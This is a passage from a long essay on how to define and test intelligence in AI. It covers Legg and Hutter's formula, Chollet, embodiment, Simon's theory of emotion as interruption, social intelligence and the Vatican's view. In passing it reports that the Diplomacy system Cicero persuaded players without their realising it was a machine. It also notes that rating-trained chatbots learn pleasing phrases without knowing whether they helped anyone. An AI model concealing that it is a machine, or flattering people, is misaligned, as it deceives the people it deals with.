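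An AI system that solves a famous mathematical problem but can't follow its own repair instructions is much like the composer. A tester who used Wang's definition alone would give it little credit for the mathematics unless solving the problem involved adapting, while one who followed Crosby and Shevlin would also give credit for the problem's difficulty.

Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, accepts Wang's definition as one among many but objects to treating it as the only one. He prefers the definition that he and his colleagues on the Stanford panel gave in 2016. They called AI a science and a set of technologies inspired by the ways people use their nervous systems and bodies to sense, learn, reason and act, though the technologies typically work quite differently. This definition includes bodies and action, and treats people as a source of ideas but not as the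 standard. Stone also lists emotional intelligence among the types of human intelligence that people now recognise, and argues that the field likewise needs to study machine intelligence from several perspectives.

Stone's main technical complaint is that Wang's definition isn't exact. "Adapt to its environment" doesn't by itself imply anything about beliefs, actions or tasks, and "insufficient" takes two and a half pages to explain. That criticism is fair, but Stone's own definition is even less exact. "Inspired by" describes where an idea came from, which a tester can't learn by examining the system. One standard sorting method works much like a card player adding each new card to a sorted hand, so on a literal reading it would count as AI. Stone might not mind, because he wants a definition for a research field and thinks policymakers should deal with specific technologies sector by sector.

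### Legg and Hutter's sum over environments

Wang thinks that intelligence comes in degrees but doesn't provide a way to calculate them. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did so in their 2007 paper *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and express this as a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

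Here $\pi$ is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. An environment, $\mu$, is whatever the agent deals with, such as a maze or a game, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The agent's intelligence, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the sum of its expected rewards over all environments in $E$, each multiplied by $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

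Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, which keeps the total finite even though there are infinitely many environments. The weighting also builds in Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that follows this principle will do well in simple environments, which have the most weight.

The agent isn't told which environment it is in. It has to try things, work out what earns a reward and act on what it has learned. Legg and Hutter's measure therefore tests how well the agent copes with uncertainty, without mentioning bodies, emotions or people.

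Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Agent A does very well in the two simpler ones and badly in the most complex. Agent B is mediocre in the two simpler ones and perfect in the most complex.

| Complexity $K$ | Weight $2^{-K}$ | A's reward | A's weighted reward | B's reward | B's weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
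| 3 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.113 | 0.5 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 1.0 | 0.031 |
| **Total** | | | **0.34** | | **0.22** |

Agent A wins easily, but the ranking depends on the weights. With equal weights, B's average reward would be slightly higher, at 0.67 against 0.63.

Suppose that the 5-bit environment is the only one with other people in it. Agent A is nearly hopeless with people, yet its total is more than 1.5 times B's. B would overtake A only if the environment with people had a weight of more than one sixth, which would make it almost as simple as the simplest of the three. An environment with a real person in it would have a far smaller weight than in this example, because the program that produces it has to produce the person too. Even if 1,000 bits were enough for that, the weight would be $2^{-1000}$, which has about 300 zeros after the decimal point.

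A defender of the formula could say that it is meant to measure general learning ability, not usefulness to humans, and that a bonus for environments with people would bring back the human standard. An agent that learns quickly in every simple environment probably has a general method, which should also help it learn about people. Some simple environments also contain other agents, such as a player that copies its opponent's last move, which can be programmed in a few lines of code.

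This is a reasonable defence of the formula as a theory of learning from scratch. It is much less convincing as a defence of using the total to measure intelligence in the ordinary sense, because agent A's total would hide its failure with people. José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues made the related criticism in 2011 that weights of this kind often make the chance of meeting another agent almost zero. They proposed testing agents among others whose intelligence had already been measured.

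The weights still depend partly on human judgement. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and in a language with a one-word command for "a person", the environment with people might be the simplest. Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed in 2015 that the choice of language can change the results so much that the measure is "entirely subjective". No general method exists for finding the shortest program either, so nobody can calculate the exact total for a real agent. An evaluator has to choose a sample of environments and decide how much weight to give each, and may as well state those choices openly.

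Wang raises a different objection, that the definition ignores resources. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible total by considering every possibility, which would take unlimited computing power. Legg and Hutter had already argued that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources it uses, and that adding limits would be "either superfluous, or wrong". Wang answers that all the intelligence tests he knows of have a time limit, even if it is only implicit, and that people don't regard checking every possibility as an intelligent way to solve a problem. He is right about the tests, and in practice an evaluator who ignores resources could rank a system that needs a month and a warehouse of computers above one that gives nearly as good an answer in a minute.

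Wang also objects that in this framework an agent's actions can change its rewards but not its environment. This is overstated, because the environment can respond to everything the agent has done so far. If the agent opens a door, for example, the door can stay open. The only thing the agent cannot change is the environment's underlying program.

### Chollet on skill and intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over a range of tasks. The measure accounts for the system's *priors* (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and how far each task differs from what it has already encountered. Roughly, his formula divides the difficulty of generalising to each task by the sum of the priors and experience the system used, then averages the results over the tasks.

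Suppose two programs become equally skilled at a board game, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million. On Chollet's definition, the one that needed fewer games is much more intelligent, provided its developers didn't give it a winning strategy at the start.

Chollet separates skill from intelligence because developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. In 2019, for example, OpenAI's program for the video game *Dota 2* beat the world champions after playing the equivalent of 45,000 years of games against itself. The program was skilled, but by human standards it learned very slowly.

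Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet keeps a version of the human standard. He argues that no system can be good at learning every conceivable task, so tests should use tasks that make sense to people. He also wants people and machines to start with similar priors, based on the basic knowledge that psychologists attribute to infants, such as that objects persist, that small collections have a number, and that some things act in pursuit of goals. The ARC-AGI puzzles, which Chollet developed from this definition, test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.

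The definition is difficult to apply to language models because outsiders seldom know what developers trained them on. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell says she doesn't know how to talk about transferring knowledge to a new area "when something's been trained on everything". A tester can write new puzzles, but they may closely resemble thousands in the model's training data.

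The definition also does not count knowledge a system already has. A surgeon who took twenty years to master an operation may be a less efficient learner than a clever student, but a patient would still want the surgeon. A hospital buying an AI system should likewise test how well it performs the hospital's own tasks. Chollet's measure is more useful for predicting how well the system will perform when those tasks change.

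### Stable and unstable worlds

The economist Frank Knight gave the distinction between risk and uncertainty its standard form in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). An insurer can estimate how many of ten thousand similar houses will burn down in a year and set its premiums accordingly. Someone who opens a new type of business has no large group of similar cases to learn from. Knight argued that profit is the reward for bearing this kind of uncertainty, because businesses can insure against ordinary risks.

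The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer applies this distinction to AI. In *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022), he argues that complex algorithms do best in stable, well-defined situations with plenty of data, and that human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty. One of his examples is Google Flu Trends, which used counts of certain internet searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu symptoms. It missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009, which came out of season, and after Google's engineers revised it, it repeatedly overestimated the number of visits. Konstantinos Katsikopoulos, Gigerenzer and colleagues later found that a rule which assumed the rate of visits would be the same as in the latest official figures made smaller errors than Google's system.

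This is good evidence that more data can make forecasts worse in a changing world, but not that people cope with uncertainty better than machines. The simple rule is a short algorithm, so a machine could use it and perhaps learn when to use it.

Anima Anandkumar's weather models fit Gigerenzer's argument in one respect. The atmosphere is hard to predict, but it follows the same physics every year, and there are decades of records. Language models fit his argument less well. People use them for many kinds of problems that are neither stable nor well defined, and often find the answers useful. Gigerenzer's principle is a reason to check how much worse a system does when conditions change, but it doesn't predict how large the drop will be.

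Mitchell makes a similar point about jobs. She uses the philosopher Shannon Vallor's phrase "the tyranny of tasks" for the habit of dividing the world into tasks and measuring AI by them. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would soon interpret medical images better. Ten years later, AI systems can beat doctors on image-reading tests, but there is a shortage of radiologists. Mitchell thinks this is because the job is more open-ended than the tests. The shortage is weak support for her explanation, because Hinton's prediction may have put people off becoming radiologists, as she half-jokingly suggests. But the test results weren't enough to predict what would happen to the job.

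### Bodies, situations and exploration

Forecasting is only part of coping with uncertainty. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. By this definition, a program that only forecasts rain lacks the second ability, which a person shows by checking the forecast and taking an umbrella. An evaluator who accepts Chen's definition has to test both whether a system's predictions come true and what the system does with them.

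The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that intelligence needs a body. His *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) criticized programs that followed explicit rules. To apply a rule, a program has to determine whether the rule fits the situation. If it needs a second rule for that, it needs a third to determine when the second applies, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this problem because they are already in a situation, with bodies, needs and habits that make some things stand out as relevant. For example, a thirsty person in a kitchen notices the tap without first checking whether the other objects in the room are relevant.

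Chen replies that AI agents can now have cameras, other sensors and mechanical limbs, so a lack of perception and movement needn't limit their intelligence. Chen rightly adds that this closes the gap only in perception and movement, and leaves open how intelligent the agents are. A machine with an excellent camera could still fail to pick out what matters in a scene. Language models are a better answer to Dreyfus's argument about rules, because they learn from examples what is usually relevant instead of following written rules.

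In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks began applying a similar idea to engineering, building robots that kept sensing their surroundings instead of consulting a detailed internal map. One layer of control made a robot avoid obstacles, another made it wander, and another sent it towards places it could see in the distance. Each layer connected sensors to movement fairly directly. Brooks also pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could move and sense well, but very little time after that to produce human reasoning. He inferred that reasoning is fairly simple once the ability to move and sense is in place.

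The time evolution took to produce an ability isn't a reliable guide to how hard engineers will find it, but the history of AI partly supports Brooks, since machines mastered chess long before they could tidy a room. ZME Science's *Two Neuroscientists Explain What You Probably Get Wrong About AI* gives one reason researchers underestimated such abilities. People took stacking a dishwasher or cooking dinner for granted, so they didn't consider these tasks part of intelligence, even though they build on bodily control that babies spend a long time developing.

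Babies and small children also spend much of their time exploring, which Alison Gopnik contrasts with pursuing a goal. In a 2014 experiment, Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and colleagues showed four- and five-year-olds and adults a machine that lit up when someone put the right blocks on it. Some of them saw evidence that the machine needed two particular blocks at once. When they then saw new blocks, the children were more likely than the adults to consider that the machine might again need a combination. The adults tended to assume that a single block was enough. That assumption is usually a good one, but it made them slower to learn an unusual rule.

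Gopnik thinks language models pass on what other people have found out. Complexity's *What Kind of Intelligence Is an LLM?* reports that she compared them to a university library and called them "cultural technologies". Gopnik (2026), in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, also uses the folk tale of stone soup, in which villagers supply all the other ingredients and are then amazed by a soup made from a stone. The library comparison fits a model that answers from what it has read, but it fits less well when a model runs an experiment, gets an unexpected result and tries something else, since libraries don't do that.

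### The second red button

Mitchell's example of a broken dishwasher combines these arguments. ChatGPT tells the owner to press "the red button", but the owner finds two. The instruction is then unclear, and more knowledge of dishwashers in general may not help. Mitchell objects to separating reasoning from action because, as Antipov relates, she thinks human intelligence developed above all for dealing with the environment and other people.

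A person might look for a symbol on each button, check which one matches the description in the manual, and press the one that can do less harm if the guess is wrong. They would then watch what happened and, if necessary, try the other. This takes a sense of what is relevant, as Dreyfus would expect, and some of the exploration that interests Gopnik. It is also adaptation with insufficient knowledge in Wang's sense.

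One answer to Mitchell is that agents can already do this in software. An agent repairing a program can run it, read the error message, guess the cause, change a line and run it again. Neither Wang's definition nor Legg and Hutter's requires the environment to be physical. A computer system can also change unexpectedly, for example when another user edits a file in the middle of a job. The claim that AI only produces text about the world therefore applies to chatbots but not to agents.

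Learning by trial and error is easier in software, however. A developer can usually restore the files and let an agent try again many times, but can't reset a flooded kitchen this way. Success in software shows that a system can act, observe and correct itself there, but not that it can do so in a kitchen. A tester would have to check that in a kitchen or a good simulation of one.

The tester would also have to check that the system was using its visual input. Mitchell describes an AI system that seemed good at reasoning about diagrams in scientific papers. When researchers gave it the questions without the diagrams, it could still answer them, because the wording of the questions revealed the answers. For the dishwasher, a tester could swap the buttons' positions and see whether the system changed its choice.

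### Needed to acquire intelligence, or part of it

The best-known reply to Dreyfus and Brooks is that a paralysed person is still intelligent. The physicist Stephen Hawking did much of his work when he could hardly move. Losing the use of his body didn't make him less intelligent, so moving one's own body can't be part of intelligence.

A supporter of Dreyfus could answer that Hawking had a healthy childhood, and that a person might need a body to acquire intelligence even if an adult can do without most of its movements. Needing a body to become intelligent is different from needing one to stay intelligent, and one can separate the two by asking what would happen if a person lost the use of their body after becoming intelligent.

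There is also evidence against a strong version of the claim about acquiring intelligence. Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, and many children who have it never walk. In 2002, Alexander von Gontard and colleagues tested children with the disease and found that their general intelligence was in the normal range. The finding shows that a mind can develop without normal movement. It doesn't show that a mind could develop without any contact with the world, because these children have bodies, and they see, hear, feel and get other people to move things for them.

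Language models complicate the question further, because they learn from text written by people with bodies. Mitchell mentions George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez's argument that human embodiment is a very important part of understanding mathematics. Yet in 2026 an AI model without a body solved the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Perhaps people could only have developed geometry by moving around in space, in which case the result depended on human bodies even though the system that found it had none.

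The distinction matters for evaluation because an intelligence test needs to cover only what is part of intelligence. If a body is just one way of acquiring intelligence, a system that acquired it another way should not lose marks for having no body. A test of manual skill would then help a buyer judge whether a robot can do the job, but it would not measure the robot's intelligence.

Coping with uncertainty is part of intelligence, because a person who could no longer act sensibly when information was missing would be less intelligent, even if they could still recite everything they knew and solve any textbook problem. Exploration is both a way to develop intelligence and a part of it. Children need it to learn how the world works, and adults still have to decide what to find out before they act. An evaluator should therefore include some tasks in which the system has to notice that it lacks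 information and find it.

Such tasks don't require a robot. A paralysed engineer with a broken dishwasher could ask someone to read out the symbols on the buttons, press one and describe what happened. A tester could give a language model the same opportunity by having the dishwasher's owner answer its questions truthfully but volunteer nothing. A model that asked whether there was more than one red button before telling the owner to press anything would deserve more credit than one that gave correct instructions for a different machine.

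## Arguments for and against counting emotional and social abilities

People use "emotion in AI" to mean at least five things. Suppose an AI system answers a clinic's phone and books appointments. It tells a caller that the clinic must reschedule him for the third time, and he replies "Fine" in a flat voice. A minute later he mentions that his chest has felt tight since breakfast.

| Sense of "emotion in AI" | What it would mean in this call | What it concerns |
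|---|---|---|
| Recognising emotions | The system detects from the word and the voice that the caller is angry | Intelligence |
| Reasoning about emotions | It works out that he feels ignored, and that a date six weeks away would make this worse | Intelligence |
| Expressing emotions | It apologises in a warm voice | Intelligence, if the system chooses an expression that suits the situation |
| Having internal states that do an emotion's work | Something in it gives the chest pain priority over the booking | Intelligence, as a means of setting priorities |
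| Feeling emotions | It is alarmed, and being alarmed feels like something | Consciousness |

Recognising emotions and reasoning about them are the emotional abilities easiest to count as intelligence, because a tester can check the answers. Expressing emotion does not by itself require intelligence, since a recorded apology can sound warm.

Someone who holds the process reading of "simulating intelligence" could require an internal state that functions as an emotion, because such a state is one of the system's inner steps, while someone who holds the task reading would only care that the system stopped booking and dealt with the chest pain. A definition of intelligence can leave out feeling without implying that feeling is unimportant.

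Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Artificial Emotion*. They use "artificial emotional intelligence" for recognising, interpreting and responding to people's emotions, and "artificial emotion" for emotion-like states that affect a system's own decisions. In one of their examples, the iCub robot moved less, and more cautiously, as its battery ran down. The low battery had some of the effects of anxiety, but Li and colleagues don't take such a state to imply feeling.

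The usual definition of emotional intelligence includes using and managing emotions, which in people partly means their own. A machine may have no emotions of its own, so an evaluator using this definition has to decide whether that part applies.

### Simon's argument from interruption

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser complained that computer programs, unlike people, thought without emotion and pursued one aim at a time. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, agreed that this was true of the programs of the day and tried to explain what they lacked.

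Simon starts from the claim that the human nervous system does only a few things at once, so it needs a way to share its time among many needs. The simplest is a queue, in which a new goal waits until the current one is finished. A person can also build several aims into one goal. Simon's example is a gentleman who wants food, but also wants it to be roast beef, paid for and cooked, and eaten with a knife and fork in a dinner jacket. Simon says that neither arrangement needs anything like emotion.

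A queue fails when something can't wait, such as a car approaching someone who is crossing a road and thinking about lunch. Simon concludes that a creature in an unpredictable world needs an *interrupt system*. Part of the creature must keep watch while the rest works, and be able to stop the current activity and start another. Three kinds of thing can trigger an interruption: sudden events such as a loud noise, bodily needs such as severe thirst, and memories that provoke anxiety.

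In people, such interruptions come with a racing heart and reports of strong feeling. Simon therefore identifies emotion with the interruption mechanism. He largely ignores the feelings and admits that the theory probably doesn't cover some emotions, such as those that music arouses.

The theory explains why a beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road and gets flustered, and why both happen less with practice. It also explains why dealing with people is so emotional. Other people are the most active, unpredictable and important part of anyone's surroundings. An experienced salesman finds customers less stressful than a new salesman does because he can predict how they will react.

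Simon was explaining human behaviour, so his argument applies to a machine only if it also has several goals, limited capacity and surroundings that change while it works. Modern computers partly avoid the limit on attention, because one copy of a program can monitor the surroundings while another works. But a robot with one arm still has to decide what to put down, and the clinic's system has only one conversation with the caller.

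### Minsky, Picard and the other ways to interrupt

Marvin Minsky went further than Simon. Li and colleagues quote his 1986 remark that the real question is whether machines can be intelligent without emotions. In *The Emotion Machine* (2006), he described emotions as different ways of thinking that each switch some mental resources on and others off. Anger, for example, makes a person act faster and plan less carefully. On this account, an engineer couldn't treat emotion as a separate part and leave it out.

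The engineer Rosalind Picard argued in *Affective Computing* (1997) that computers that deal with people should be able to recognise and express emotions, because people use emotions to communicate. She also argued, based partly on studies of patients with brain injuries, that some computers might need mechanisms that work like emotions in order to make good decisions. She didn't think that every computer needed either ability.

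The usual objection is that other mechanisms could do the same job as emotions. Ordinary computers have had interrupts for decades. When someone presses a key, the processor pauses its current task, handles the keystroke and then resumes, and nobody considers this an emotional response. A hospital's written rules for deciding which patient to treat first also set priorities without emotion. Li and colleagues point out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, used no emotional mechanism.

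AlphaGo is weak evidence against Simon, since nothing urgent happens to a Go program outside the game. The keyboard example is stronger because it shows that a system can have interruption without emotion. Even if intelligent agents need interruption, it doesn't follow that they need emotion.

A defender of Simon could reply that emotions do more than interrupt. Fear also brings in new goals, directs attention to the threat and leaves a memory that speeds up the next response. But an engineer could build each of these separately. Yann LeCun, another AI researcher, avoids the problem by using the word "emotion" more broadly. Li and colleagues report that he expects autonomous machines to have equivalents of emotions because they will have signals of how bad their situation is and a component that learns to anticipate those signals. With so broad a usage, it is nearly true by definition that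 such machines have emotions.

In *Why Robots Will Have Emotions* (1981), the philosopher Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher started from premises like Simon's. They argued that emotions would arise from mechanisms that any intelligent system with many motives and limited powers needs anyway. If they are right, a robot's emotions would be a by-product of its intelligence, and a tester would gain little by looking for them.

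There is some evidence that emotion-like mechanisms improve performance. Li and colleagues describe a memory system that sorted what it learned partly by emotional similarity. On one dataset it scored 51.1 per cent, against 46.1 for a version without this feature, and on another 89.3 against 80.0. But both datasets were about recognising people's emotions, so the results don't show that the mechanism would help with other tasks. Researchers have also found emotion-like states inside language models, but this doesn't show that intelligence requires them.

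Simon's argument therefore supports counting the ability to set priorities under pressure, whatever produces it. A tester could give an agent a long job and interrupt it twice, once with something urgent and once with something loud but not urgent. A good agent would switch to the urgent task, ignore the other interruption, and then finish the original job.

### Other minds as the hardest problem

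Simon treats other people as one of several sources of interruptions, but the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey thought they were the reason high intelligence evolved. In *The Social Function of Intellect* (1976), he was puzzled that apes could solve difficult problems in laboratories when their lives in the wild seemed to require little of the sort. The gorillas he had watched in central Africa had plenty of food and few predators, and did little except eat, sleep and play.

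Humphrey answered that the difficult part of their lives was dealing with each other. A nut's shell stays the same after an ape learns to crack it, but a rival that has lost one contest may try something different in the next. Each animal has to predict others that are trying to predict it, as in chess. Humphrey suggested that Robinson Crusoe faced a real test of his wits only when Man Friday arrived on his island.

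This is one of several competing hypotheses about evolution. Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species in 2017 and found that diet predicted brain size better than social life did, although brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence. Even if Humphrey was right, social life could have helped intelligence evolve without being part of it, just as a body may help a person acquire it. His argument still gives testers a reason to include problems that react to what the solver does, since human intelligence may be best at these.

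*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) bases a proposal for building AI on the evolutionary story. It objects to "solipsistic" views, which treat intelligence as something an agent has regardless of the other agents around it. It argues that a system that learns from a fixed collection of data is limited to the information in that data. For example, before physicists first carried out the double-slit experiment, which helped lead to quantum physics, a system trained on everything people knew couldn't have predicted the result.

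An agent that acts can produce its own data, but in a small and unchanging world it soon repeats the same actions and learns nothing new. Other agents prevent this by changing the world. When cheetahs become faster, gazelles have to become faster too. Opponents of similar strength also make learning possible. A beginner who plays only grandmasters never finds out what works, because it takes weaker opponents, such as other beginners, to win sometimes.

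Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues admit that this has limits. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, skilled players end up choosing among a few strategies. Imitation can also become so much easier than invention that too few agents invent anything. When they wrote, no group of artificial agents had kept building one innovation on another as human cultures do.

Their argument concerns how to produce intelligence, not what it consists of. A system can also get new information from sources other than other agents. For example, a proof-checking program can show whether the system's latest proof is correct, which may be why learning mathematics requires less interaction with other agents than learning diplomacy does.

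In his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), Blaise Agüera y Arcas makes the stronger claim that intelligence is a matter of prediction, and that other minds are especially hard to predict because they are making predictions too. If so, theory of mind is a demanding use of the same ability that forecasts the weather or the next word. Anyone who accepts this would have to include social tasks in a test of intelligence, because such a test should include difficult predictions. If the claim is right, systems that are good at prediction in general should also be good at predicting people, which testers can check.

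### Whether intelligence belongs to individuals

Humphrey and Agüera y Arcas both start from an agent that has to deal with others. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) question whether intelligence belongs to single agents. They find two kinds of individualism in discussions of AGI. *Ontological individualism* is the assumption that intelligence is a property of individual people or systems. *Methodological individualism* is the practice of testing each system alone.

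Whether to test intelligence in a social setting is a separate question from whether groups can be intelligent. A tester who thinks that only individuals are intelligent can still observe them in company, as an employer does when setting job candidates a group exercise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, by contrast, counts firms, academic communities and even humanity as a whole as things that can be intelligent. A hospital ward, for example, can treat a patient whom none of its staff could treat alone.

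Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that tests in social settings might reveal harms that tests of isolated tasks miss. They also argue that every definition of AGI includes a judgement about what is worth doing. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work", a definition that counts comforting someone only when it is paid work.

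*Man and Machine* (2013) proposed defining intelligence as how well something performs in social situations, together with the inner design behind that performance. If that were the whole definition, a brilliant but socially awkward mathematician would get a low rating. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues say that the dominant vision of AI wrongly treats intelligence as "autonomous rather than social and relational". They think this vision leads developers to try to replace people instead of helping them work together.

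One of their co-authors, the computer scientist Michael I. Jordan, develops the point in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025). He objects that developers have made "intelligence" their main goal and human cognition their baseline. He thinks this neglects how much of human intelligence is social and cultural in origin, and treats the social effects of technology as an afterthought. He wants engineers to combine computing with economics and design whole systems for the general good, taking into account the people in them.

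If a navigation app sends every driver down the same quiet street, each driver gets a reasonable answer, but together they cause a traffic jam. A test that marked one answer at a time would miss this, however much social knowledge it covered. Jordan's argument is therefore a case for evaluating what happens to everyone when many people use a system, rather than for adding a social score to an intelligence test. It is also a case for caring less about whether to call the system intelligent. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he objects to the term "artificial intelligence" itself and calls "superintelligence" a science-fiction term.

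Jordan also thinks people misidentify what they are talking to when they use a language model. In Thriving on Overload's *Michael I. Jordan on a collectivist perspective on AI* (2025), he says they are dealing with "a collective, not a singular intelligence", because the model's input came from billions of people. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), which Alison Gopnik wrote with the political scientist Henry Farrell and others, also offers an alternative to seeing the models as intelligent agents. But the origin of a model's knowledge can't by itself settle whether the model is an individual intelligence, because people also get most of what they know from others and are still individually more or less intelligent.

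Individual social ability can still matter under the collective view. *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence* (Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra, 2025) cites studies in which theory of mind predicted how well groups of people performed, and hypothesises that AI systems with the same ability would improve mixed groups of people and machines. If this is right, an evaluator who cares only about how groups perform still has a reason to test how well each member understands the others.

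### The Vatican's account of human intelligence

The fullest religious statement on the subject is the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from two of its departments on how artificial and human intelligence are related. Its main argument is that "intelligence" means different things for AI and for humans. The meaning in AI is functional, so a system counts as intelligent if it produces suitable responses, however it produces them, while human intelligence is a faculty of the whole person.

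The note uses Thomas Aquinas's distinction between *intellect*, which grasps a truth directly, and *reason*, which works towards one step by step. Both belong to a being with a body, who learns from experiences such as illness, reconciliation with someone or a sunset. Human intelligence is also relational, because people learn with and through one another. The note's examples of intelligence include a craftsman who sees a form in raw material and a friend who knows the right thing to say. In its fullest sense, intelligence includes love of what is true and good.

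On this view, AI performs tasks but does not think. The Vatican repeats Pope Francis's warning that using the word "intelligence" for AI can mislead, and concludes that AI is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. Pope Leo XIV took the same position in his 2026 encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*, writing that AI systems may simulate empathy but "do not understand what they produce". Esparza (2026) writes in *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ on AI* that no earlier pope had dealt with AI at such length.

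Part of this argument depends on faith, including the belief that human intelligence reflects God's. But an atheist can accept other parts, such as that the friend's tact is a kind of intelligence, or that someone who has been seriously ill may understand something that a reader of medical textbooks doesn't. The note also warns that a purely functional view may lead people to value one another by the work they can do. It says human dignity doesn't depend on any ability, which is a good reason not to treat an intelligence score as a measure of worth.

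The note says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which leaves room for change, but it is firmer about empathy, which it says no AI application can genuinely experience. Test scores cannot settle the claim about empathy because it concerns experience. A tester can accept the note's account of human intelligence and still measure how well a system chooses the right words for a grieving person.

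### Objections to the wider definition

One objection to counting emotional and social abilities is that intelligence would become too broad to measure. The psychologist Edwin Locke argued in 2005 that emotional intelligence had been defined so broadly that the concept was no longer intelligible. He thought the defensible part was just ordinary intelligence applied to emotions. The Vatican's conception of intelligence is even broader because it includes openness to the true and the good, which no test could measure.

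The reply is that these abilities can be defined narrowly and tested separately. Asking whether a system can tell anger from tiredness in a voice is no vaguer than asking whether it can summarise a report. Locke's point also supports counting them. If understanding emotions is ordinary intelligence applied to a particular subject, a broad intelligence test should sample it as it samples arithmetic. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that preferring what is easy to measure is itself a choice about what to value. They cite the psychologist Edwin Boring, who observed in 1923 that intelligence had come to mean "what the tests test".

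Emotional and social abilities remain harder to measure than mathematical ability, however, because suitable responses vary between cultures and change over time. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies. Li and colleagues point out that this can lock a model into the emotional customs of one period. A test with a single answer key would have the same problem.

Another objection is that the wider definition confuses social skill with good character. A con artist may read people better than a kind but clumsy friend does. In the board game Diplomacy, players make alliances they are free to break. Harré and colleagues describe an AI system, Cicero, that beat expert human players by predicting their plans and sending them persuasive messages, without their realising it was a machine. Winning this way takes social ability, but it isn't evidence of kindness.

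Evaluators can separate ability from *propensity*, which is what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. A trickster and a good nurse might then get the same mark for understanding people but very different marks for how they treat them. Not everyone would accept this separation. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that many definitions treat intelligence purely as a means to whatever goals an agent has, and they suggest that judging which goals are worth pursuing could also be intelligence. This seems partly right, since people do call a man foolish if he ruins his health for a promotion he doesn't want. Still, it is safer to report ability and propensity separately, because if "intelligent" also meant "good", buyers might take a high score as a promise that a system would behave well.

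Some critics think that counting emotions would make the definition include human traits that machines don't need. The interruptions Simon describes protect creatures that can get thirsty or be run over, which doesn't apply to a spreadsheet. Emotions can also interfere with work. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which people found an apologetic, expressive robot more personable than a neutral one but took considerably longer to finish a task with it. They also report a concern that a machine with negative emotions might deal with those before doing its work.

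This is a good objection to giving every machine emotion-like states. Li and colleagues themselves conclude that narrow tools don't need them, and that more autonomous systems should have them only within strict limits. The objection is much weaker against recognising and reasoning about emotions, since a vet, for example, has to understand what frightens a dog but doesn't have to share its fear.

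The objection does show that social abilities are more general than emotional ones. Any agent that lives among others, including an alien or a robot, has to work out what the others want and will do. Knowing that a flat "Fine" often means the opposite is useful only among people who talk that way. A definition meant to cover every possible mind should include social ability but not knowledge of human emotions. An evaluation of systems that work with people needs to include both.

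The most practical objection is that machines built to seem caring may mislead people. The sociologist Sherry Turkle warns that emotional robots offer company without friendship, and that users may gradually forget the value of real friendship. Humphrey noticed that people readily treat even things that can't respond as social partners, for example by trying to bargain with the weather. People will find this much harder to resist with a machine that does respond. The Vatican says that presenting AI as a person is always wrong, and gravely wrong when the purpose is fraud.

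A test could make this worse, because if it rewards warm language, developers will build systems that produce it. Li and colleagues note that a chatbot trained on ratings learns which comforting phrases people like, but gets no feedback on whether they comforted anyone.

One reply is that comfort can be real even if the machine feels nothing. Li and colleagues cite a study in which single older adults said that the robot pet LOVOT made them less lonely and gave them a sense of purpose. Other researchers compare such attachments to people's attachments to fictional characters. The comparison works only for users who know that the emotion is artificial, which is why Li and colleagues want systems to keep reminding them.

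If the definition left out emotional abilities, companies could still build machines that seem caring, but nobody would have to check them. A tester who includes these abilities can assess whether the caller to the clinic got the help he needed, and can give no credit to a system for claiming to have feelings. If the caller asks whether the voice on the line is really sorry, the tester can also score whether the system tells him that it is a machine.

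## What the public, researchers and laws mean by intelligence and AI

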